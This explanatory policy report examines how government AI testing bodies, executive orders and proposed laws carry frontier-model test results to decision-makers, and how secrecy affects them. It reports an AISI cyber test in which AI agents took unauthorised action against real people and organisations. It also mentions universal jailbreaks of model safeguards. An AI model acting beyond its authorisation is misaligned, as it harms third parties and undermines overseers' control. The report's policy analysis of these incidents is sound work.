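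Other bodies review evidence but do not test AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, draws on experts from many countries, and AISI coordinated its first edition. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which is to produce a summary report each year. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, compare AI with human abilities on nine five-level scales, including language, problem solving and robotics.

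| Body | Tests models itself? | Power over developers | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes | None | Several posts a month; one overall trends report so far |
| CAISSI | Yes | None | A few model assessments a year, plus guidance |
| EU AI Office | It may | Access, market restrictions and fines | When it enforces the rules |
| International network | Occasional joint exercises | None | After its meetings |
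| *International AI Safety Report* | No | None | Yearly, with occasional short updates |
| UN scientific panel | No | None | Yearly |
| OECD indicators | No | None | First edition in 2025 |

If a body takes two months to prepare a yearly report, its latest figures will be two months old at publication and 14 months old just before the next edition, an average of eight months. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, an eight-month-old time horizon is too low by a factor of nearly five. The time horizon in a monthly post that takes two weeks to prepare would be too low by a factor of only 1.2 on average.

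More frequent reports aren't always better. A yearly review can weigh conflicting studies and explain where experts disagree, which a single test result can't do. The OECD's broad levels go out of date slowly because AI has to improve a great deal to move up one level, but for the same reason they may not reflect a year of rapid progress. Officials should use the *International AI Safety Report* to understand the debate among experts, and AISI or CAISI for figures.

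### Who monitors AI in use?

In its 2023 report on government monitoring, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that governments knew too little about how people and organisations used AI and about the harm that followed. Testing institutes have since filled many of the gaps in knowledge about AI's capabilities, but far fewer of those about its use and harms.

Capability tests alone can't fill them. The harm from AI-assisted fraud, for instance, depends on three things:

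harm = number of attempts × success rate × average loss

AISI has developed a way to test how much models help with fraud. This gives evidence about how often fraud attempts succeed, but testing a model can't measure how many attempts fraudsters make. If a model helps them succeed in 20% of attempts, 200 people lose money when they make 1,000 attempts a month, and 200,000 do when they make a million. A police force would respond very differently to those two numbers of victims.

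Governments now know somewhat more about how people use AI. AISI found that over a third of British people have used it for emotional support or social interaction. It has also analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents can use, to learn what sort of work they do. The Trends Report found that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. These studies are valuable, but each covers only one period, and developers hold the detailed records of what their customers do. In the United States, NIST has published a review of how organisations monitor AI after they start using it. The review should help organisations such as hospitals and banks set up their own checks, but it doesn't give the government figures on AI use.

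Data on harm is still the larger gap, and the EU has gone furthest in closing it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that developers of the most capable models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It warns that the duty depends on how the law defines a serious incident. A narrow definition might exclude near misses, such as when an agent gets into a hospital's network but somebody notices before it does any damage. Such a near miss may teach regulators more than a minor incident that fits the definition.

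Britain has no compulsory reporting of AI incidents. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government promised to look at how companies could identify and report serious incidents and near misses. In America, the AI Action Plan proposes a centre where banks, power companies and others would report AI-enabled attacks so that the rest could protect themselves. IFP thinks CAISSI would need its full $84 million to help establish the centre.

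During a routine cyber test that AISI ran in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published an account of the incident, tightened the security of its tests and in October followed up with an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. A British company would have no general duty to disclose what it learned from such an incident.

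## How does a test result reach a decision, and who gets to see it?

AISI and CAISI can test a model but cannot make anyone act on the result, so somebody has to report it to a person with the power to act. The energy regulator in the earlier example kept its thirty-day deadline because nobody had told it about a newer model, and no law required anyone to.

### Who has to act, and by when?

The simplest way for a test result to reach a decision is a briefing, in which testers tell officials what they found. According to IFP, American policymakers get few briefings on frontier AI because the government has few experts to give them, and the ones they get tend to be general and sanitised. Some important questions go unanswered, such as whether an attacker could exploit the AI systems already running on secure government networks.

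In a safety framework, a developer names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and commits in advance to the safeguards it will put in place before releasing a model that crosses the threshold. But the same developer usually runs the test and judges the result. That judgement can be difficult. METR, for example, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. California requires large developers to publish and follow their frameworks, and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, which is little money for a frontier developer. A developer can also rewrite a threshold that has become inconvenient.

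Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, the scientific panel can send the AI Office an alert about a model. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. The European Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but the article doesn't oblige it to and sets no deadline for its decision.

The United States created its own category, the "covered frontier model", in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as covered. Their developers can then give the government access for up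 to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, receive the model.

| Route | Who acts | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Whoever hears it, if they choose | No deadline | The old policy continues |
| Company threshold | The developer | Usually before release | The model can still come out, though California may fine the company |
| EU panel alert | The Commission, if it chooses | No deadline in Article 90 | The model stays on the market |
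| Covered frontier model | The NSA designates it, and the developer decides whether to give access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | The developer can release it anyway |

The American order rules out compulsory licensing, so a developer can decline to take part. It also doesn't specify what should happen when a developer cooperates and the tests go badly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the criteria for covered models may also be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks.

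A draft from May allowed up to 90 days for the review, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If testers need 12 days to find a serious flaw and the developer needs 10 to fix it, a 30-day review leaves eight days to test the repaired model, while a 14-day review ends before the repair is finished.

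### Mythos and GPT-5.5

Without such a process, test results for two models were poorly communicated in spring 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was far better at attacking computer networks than earlier models, and gave it only to selected organisations. In late April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable, to the public.

The jump should not have surprised anyone in government. IFP counts more than a year of warnings that AI was approaching this level, and AISI's trend figures from December 2025 also suggested this. Yet the White House set up a task force only in the days after the release. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to an impromptu meeting.

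The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) still had no access to Mythos weeks after the release, although it helps defend power grids, hospitals and other essential services. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos by then, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI, a British institute, also had access, so it could study the model before CISA could.

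Politics may have contributed to the delay. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could have made other agencies reluctant to use its models, though the NSA evidently was not. The American testing centre, then called CAISI, lost its new head in the same weeks.

AISI found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Its testers also needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that got round the model's safeguards for every kind of malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on the company's claim that the safeguards worked.

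So although the measurements were good and fairly quick, the process failed at two points. Before the models appeared, nobody was required to prepare when the trend reached a particular level. After they appeared, nobody was required to make sure that the results and the models reached the agencies that needed them, or that an outsider tested the repair.

IFP uses the episode to argue for a larger CAISI budget. More money would have paid for more briefings and might have led to better preparation, but it would not have given CISA access to Mythos. A cheaper remedy would be to agree on the response months in advance, when officials could argue about the details calmly. The government could decide, for example, that once any model completes the 32-step attack, CISA must get access within two days and the regulators for power, banking and health must get a briefing within a week.

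### What the June order changed

Executive Order 14409 addresses some of these failures. It gives CISA a part in designing the tests and the framework for access. CISA also had 30 days to make it easier for states and infrastructure operators to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of such operators. The Treasury had the same deadline to set up a clearinghouse that would look for software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. But the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

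The White House completed its framework for developers by August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies outside the process, researchers and allied governments would have to guess how it worked. A later Axios report said that even participating companies had to rely on memory, because officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version at the meeting in early August. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

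Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers only models that are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. That would at least restrict internal use for a month, which most rules on AI releases do not.

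The exclusion of open models is odd, because testing before release matters more for them. A developer that finds a flaw in a closed model after release can repair or withdraw it, but nobody can do either once people have downloaded an open model. The best open models are mostly Chinese, and their developers would probably not have volunteered them for an American review. But the exclusion also covers any American company that releases a powerful open model.

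Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Testers would then see something like the final safeguards, which would help with the problem AISI had with GPT-5.5. But testing a near-final model would also leave less time to fix a serious flaw, and a company that has already announced a release date will be reluctant to move it.

### Eighteen days without two models

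On 12 June, ten days after the president signed an order based on voluntary cooperation, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department relied on a rarely used power over exports. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone.

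Five senators set out these events in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

The department had cited a national security concern without saying what it was. Officials later described it as a narrow jailbreak. After private negotiations, the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all restrictions on 30 June. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

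A test result may have started the episode but had little influence on how it ended. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic turned it off, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, however, the outcome depended mainly on a struggle between the president's advisers, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and a former AI adviser. The government had been slow to respond in April to a capability that everybody could see coming, but in June it acted within hours, on a standard that outsiders could not examine.

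The most important question in the senators' letter is how the administration distinguishes between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the developer can repair, and a capability that creates an unacceptable risk. AISI has found a way round the safeguards of every system it has tested, so if one jailbreak were enough to suspend a model, the government would have to suspend them all. An official needs to know how much effort the jailbreak took, what it let a user do, and whether other available models would already do the same.

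The senators also warned that customers who can't predict such suspensions may switch to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. The rise may have had other causes, but a hospital or power company that had built its security around Mythos 5 would have good reason to want a second supplier.

### Are results on American models public again?

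In the week between the executive order and the suspension, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's work on AI and accepted that some information needed protection, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on such findings, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models.

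Two assessments of Chinese models then appeared in July. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July on its cover but gives the developer's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it at least nine days after the cover date. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) announced the other, CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI, on 23 July.

CAISI had resumed publishing test results, but in an August letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna complained that it no longer published any on Chinese propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). CAISI was supposed to study both under the administration's own AI Action Plan. The GLM-5.2 assessment supports his complaint, since it covers capabilities, security and safeguards but not propaganda. Khanna asked for an explanation by 1 September. CAISI's director had resigned in July, and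 the head of NIST was also running the centre.

CAISI does not seem to have published a separate assessment of any American model since June. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes scores for Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but only for comparison with the Chinese model. It shows that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into attacks (57.2% against 40.7%), but does not assess whether either model was safe to release.

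Some of the centre's work is still being published. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks AI poses in chemistry and the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. In late November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, therefore goes too far in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Methods and benchmarks are useful to other testers, but a legislator can't use them to find out what a particular model did.

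In the same story, two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the centre might gain influence and money from being closer to the president. Both could happen, and outsiders who never see the original results would find it hard to tell whether the findings had been softened.

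Openness was also limited before June. The Congressional Research Service notes that the centre's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Disclosure had depended on the centre's own choices and on what developers would accept, and the June instruction restricted it.

### What does secrecy protect?

Keeping a test secret can prevent misuse. A detailed test of how to attack a power station could show criminals which methods work and help them improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. An intelligence agency may also want to base a test on secret knowledge of real weaknesses, and publishing that test would show the owners of foreign networks what to repair.

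Secret questions also make a test harder to cheat. Developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen, or tune it to score just below a threshold they don't know. Developers may also be more candid in private. A company that expects every weakness to be made public has a reason to give testers less access, which matters a great deal when cooperation is voluntary. METR learned far more about Anthropic's internal work once the two had agreed on what METR would redact.

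These are strong reasons to keep the tasks, the methods of attack and some company data secret, but weaker reasons to hide the scores. CAISI keeps the questions in PortBench private but publishes the results. In a report about a Chinese model, it also published how well American models build attacks. OpenAI advertised a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on the same kind of test, so criminals can already use developers' announcements to find out which model is best at hacking.

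Hiding the results makes it harder for people to make good decisions. Legislators can't judge whether a threshold in a bill is sensible. A hospital that buys AI can read about the flaws in Chinese models but not those in the American models it is more likely to use, and could wrongly assume that the American models have none. Officials also lose a way to judge their advisers, because nobody outside can check an expert's prediction against a classified result.

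Secrecy also makes it harder to catch the government's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director has a large part in setting the threshold for covered models and then decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch an error. Smaller developers also object to the secrecy. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that critics told Fortune the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Small developers have to guess where the threshold lies, while a large developer that submits model after model will gradually learn it.

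### Could summaries, delays or private briefings work?

A published summary could give most users what they need without showing attackers how to carry out an attack, but it has to include enough detail to interpret. If the energy regulator reads only that a model poses "elevated cyber risk", it still can't choose between three days and thirty. It could choose if the summary stated that the model broke into a typical company's network in 30 of 100 runs, that nobody was defending the network, and how much time and computing power each run used, none of which would teach anyone how to break in. AISI already publishes results in roughly this form, including the result on the 32-step attack, which is good evidence that a government can do so safely.

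Whoever writes the summary could still make the results look better than they are. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint independent research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and do not depend on AI developers for money. They could also check that a public summary matches the classified report. But the Pentagon funds them, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure from it.

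Delaying publication would give a developer time to repair a flaw before attackers hear of it. Security researchers commonly do this with ordinary software, often giving the maker about 90 days. For AI capabilities, 90 days could be too long. AISI found that open models matched the cyber abilities of closed ones after four to seven months. If an open model catches up in four months, or about 120 days, and the regulator needs 60 days to change its rule and companies need 30 days to comply, then

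120 − 60 − 30 = 30 days

The regulator would have to see the result within 30 days of the closed model's release. A sensible policy would be to publish the capability score within those 30 days and withhold the details of any unfixed jailbreak for longer, but only until a set deadline, so that a slow developer couldn't delay publication forever.

Private briefings for people with security clearance are the best way to handle the most dangerous details. The five senators accepted this when they asked for a public reply with a classified annex if necessary. But a senator who learns at one that a model failed a test can't repeat it in a debate or explain to voters why she changed her mind. Most of the aides who draft her amendments probably can't attend. The head of a small water company can't either, unless the government makes the company a trusted partner, and the government hasn't published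 criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST publish criteria based on what each organisation does.

The three methods work best together. The public would get a summary soon after release, the developer would get time to repair specific flaws, and cleared officials would see everything. The government would then have to justify each omission instead of withholding whole reports.

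### Would Congress settle the matter?

The executive branch created CAISSI and can reorganise, silence or close it. Several bills would give it a basis in law.

The AI Security and Innovation Act has gone furthest. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in late June, but it seems to have made no progress since and has not become law. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a draft from that week, would set up a centre inside NIST for five years, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency discussions on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Under these rules, the testers would have been included in the discussions in June 2026, but without a vote.

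The bill would do less to settle the dispute over publication. The director "may" publish an assessment but would not have to. Information from a developer could become public only with that developer's consent, and no government could use it to regulate the activity it concerned. The effect on publication depends largely on whether a test result counts as information from the developer. If it counts whenever the developer supplied the model, an American company could block a bad result on an unreleased model. The centre could still publish any result on a Chinese model it had downloaded, so the bill would write the present imbalance into law.

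The confidentiality rule has a reasonable purpose, since the bill gives the centre no power to demand a model and companies might otherwise refuse to share one. But Congress could protect trade secrets without letting companies block disclosure of the scores. It could require the director to publish a summary within 30 days of a model's release or give the relevant committees written reasons for withholding it. The bill requires an annual report to Congress on new and emerging capabilities, which is useful for planning but far too slow for a regulator that has to set a deadline.

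The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish the thresholds they use and how they test against them, and to explain how they use the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. A company that made a major change to its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill with support from both parties in July, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

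Publishing thresholds would help, because outsiders could notice when a company relaxed one. But the thresholds could still be poor, and a developer could still be vague about borderline results. The bill would work better if the centre published its own scores, because readers could then compare the company's account with an independent one.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have gone further by authorising $100 million for CAISI, moving it out of NIST but keeping it in the Commerce Department, and having it license the organisations that audit developers. Its chances faded because it would also have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately. Some members of the Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and long experience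 of secret work, or to the State or War departments. Those departments might protect CAISI from Commerce's interest in promoting American companies, but they classify far more of their work, so the public could easily see even fewer test results.
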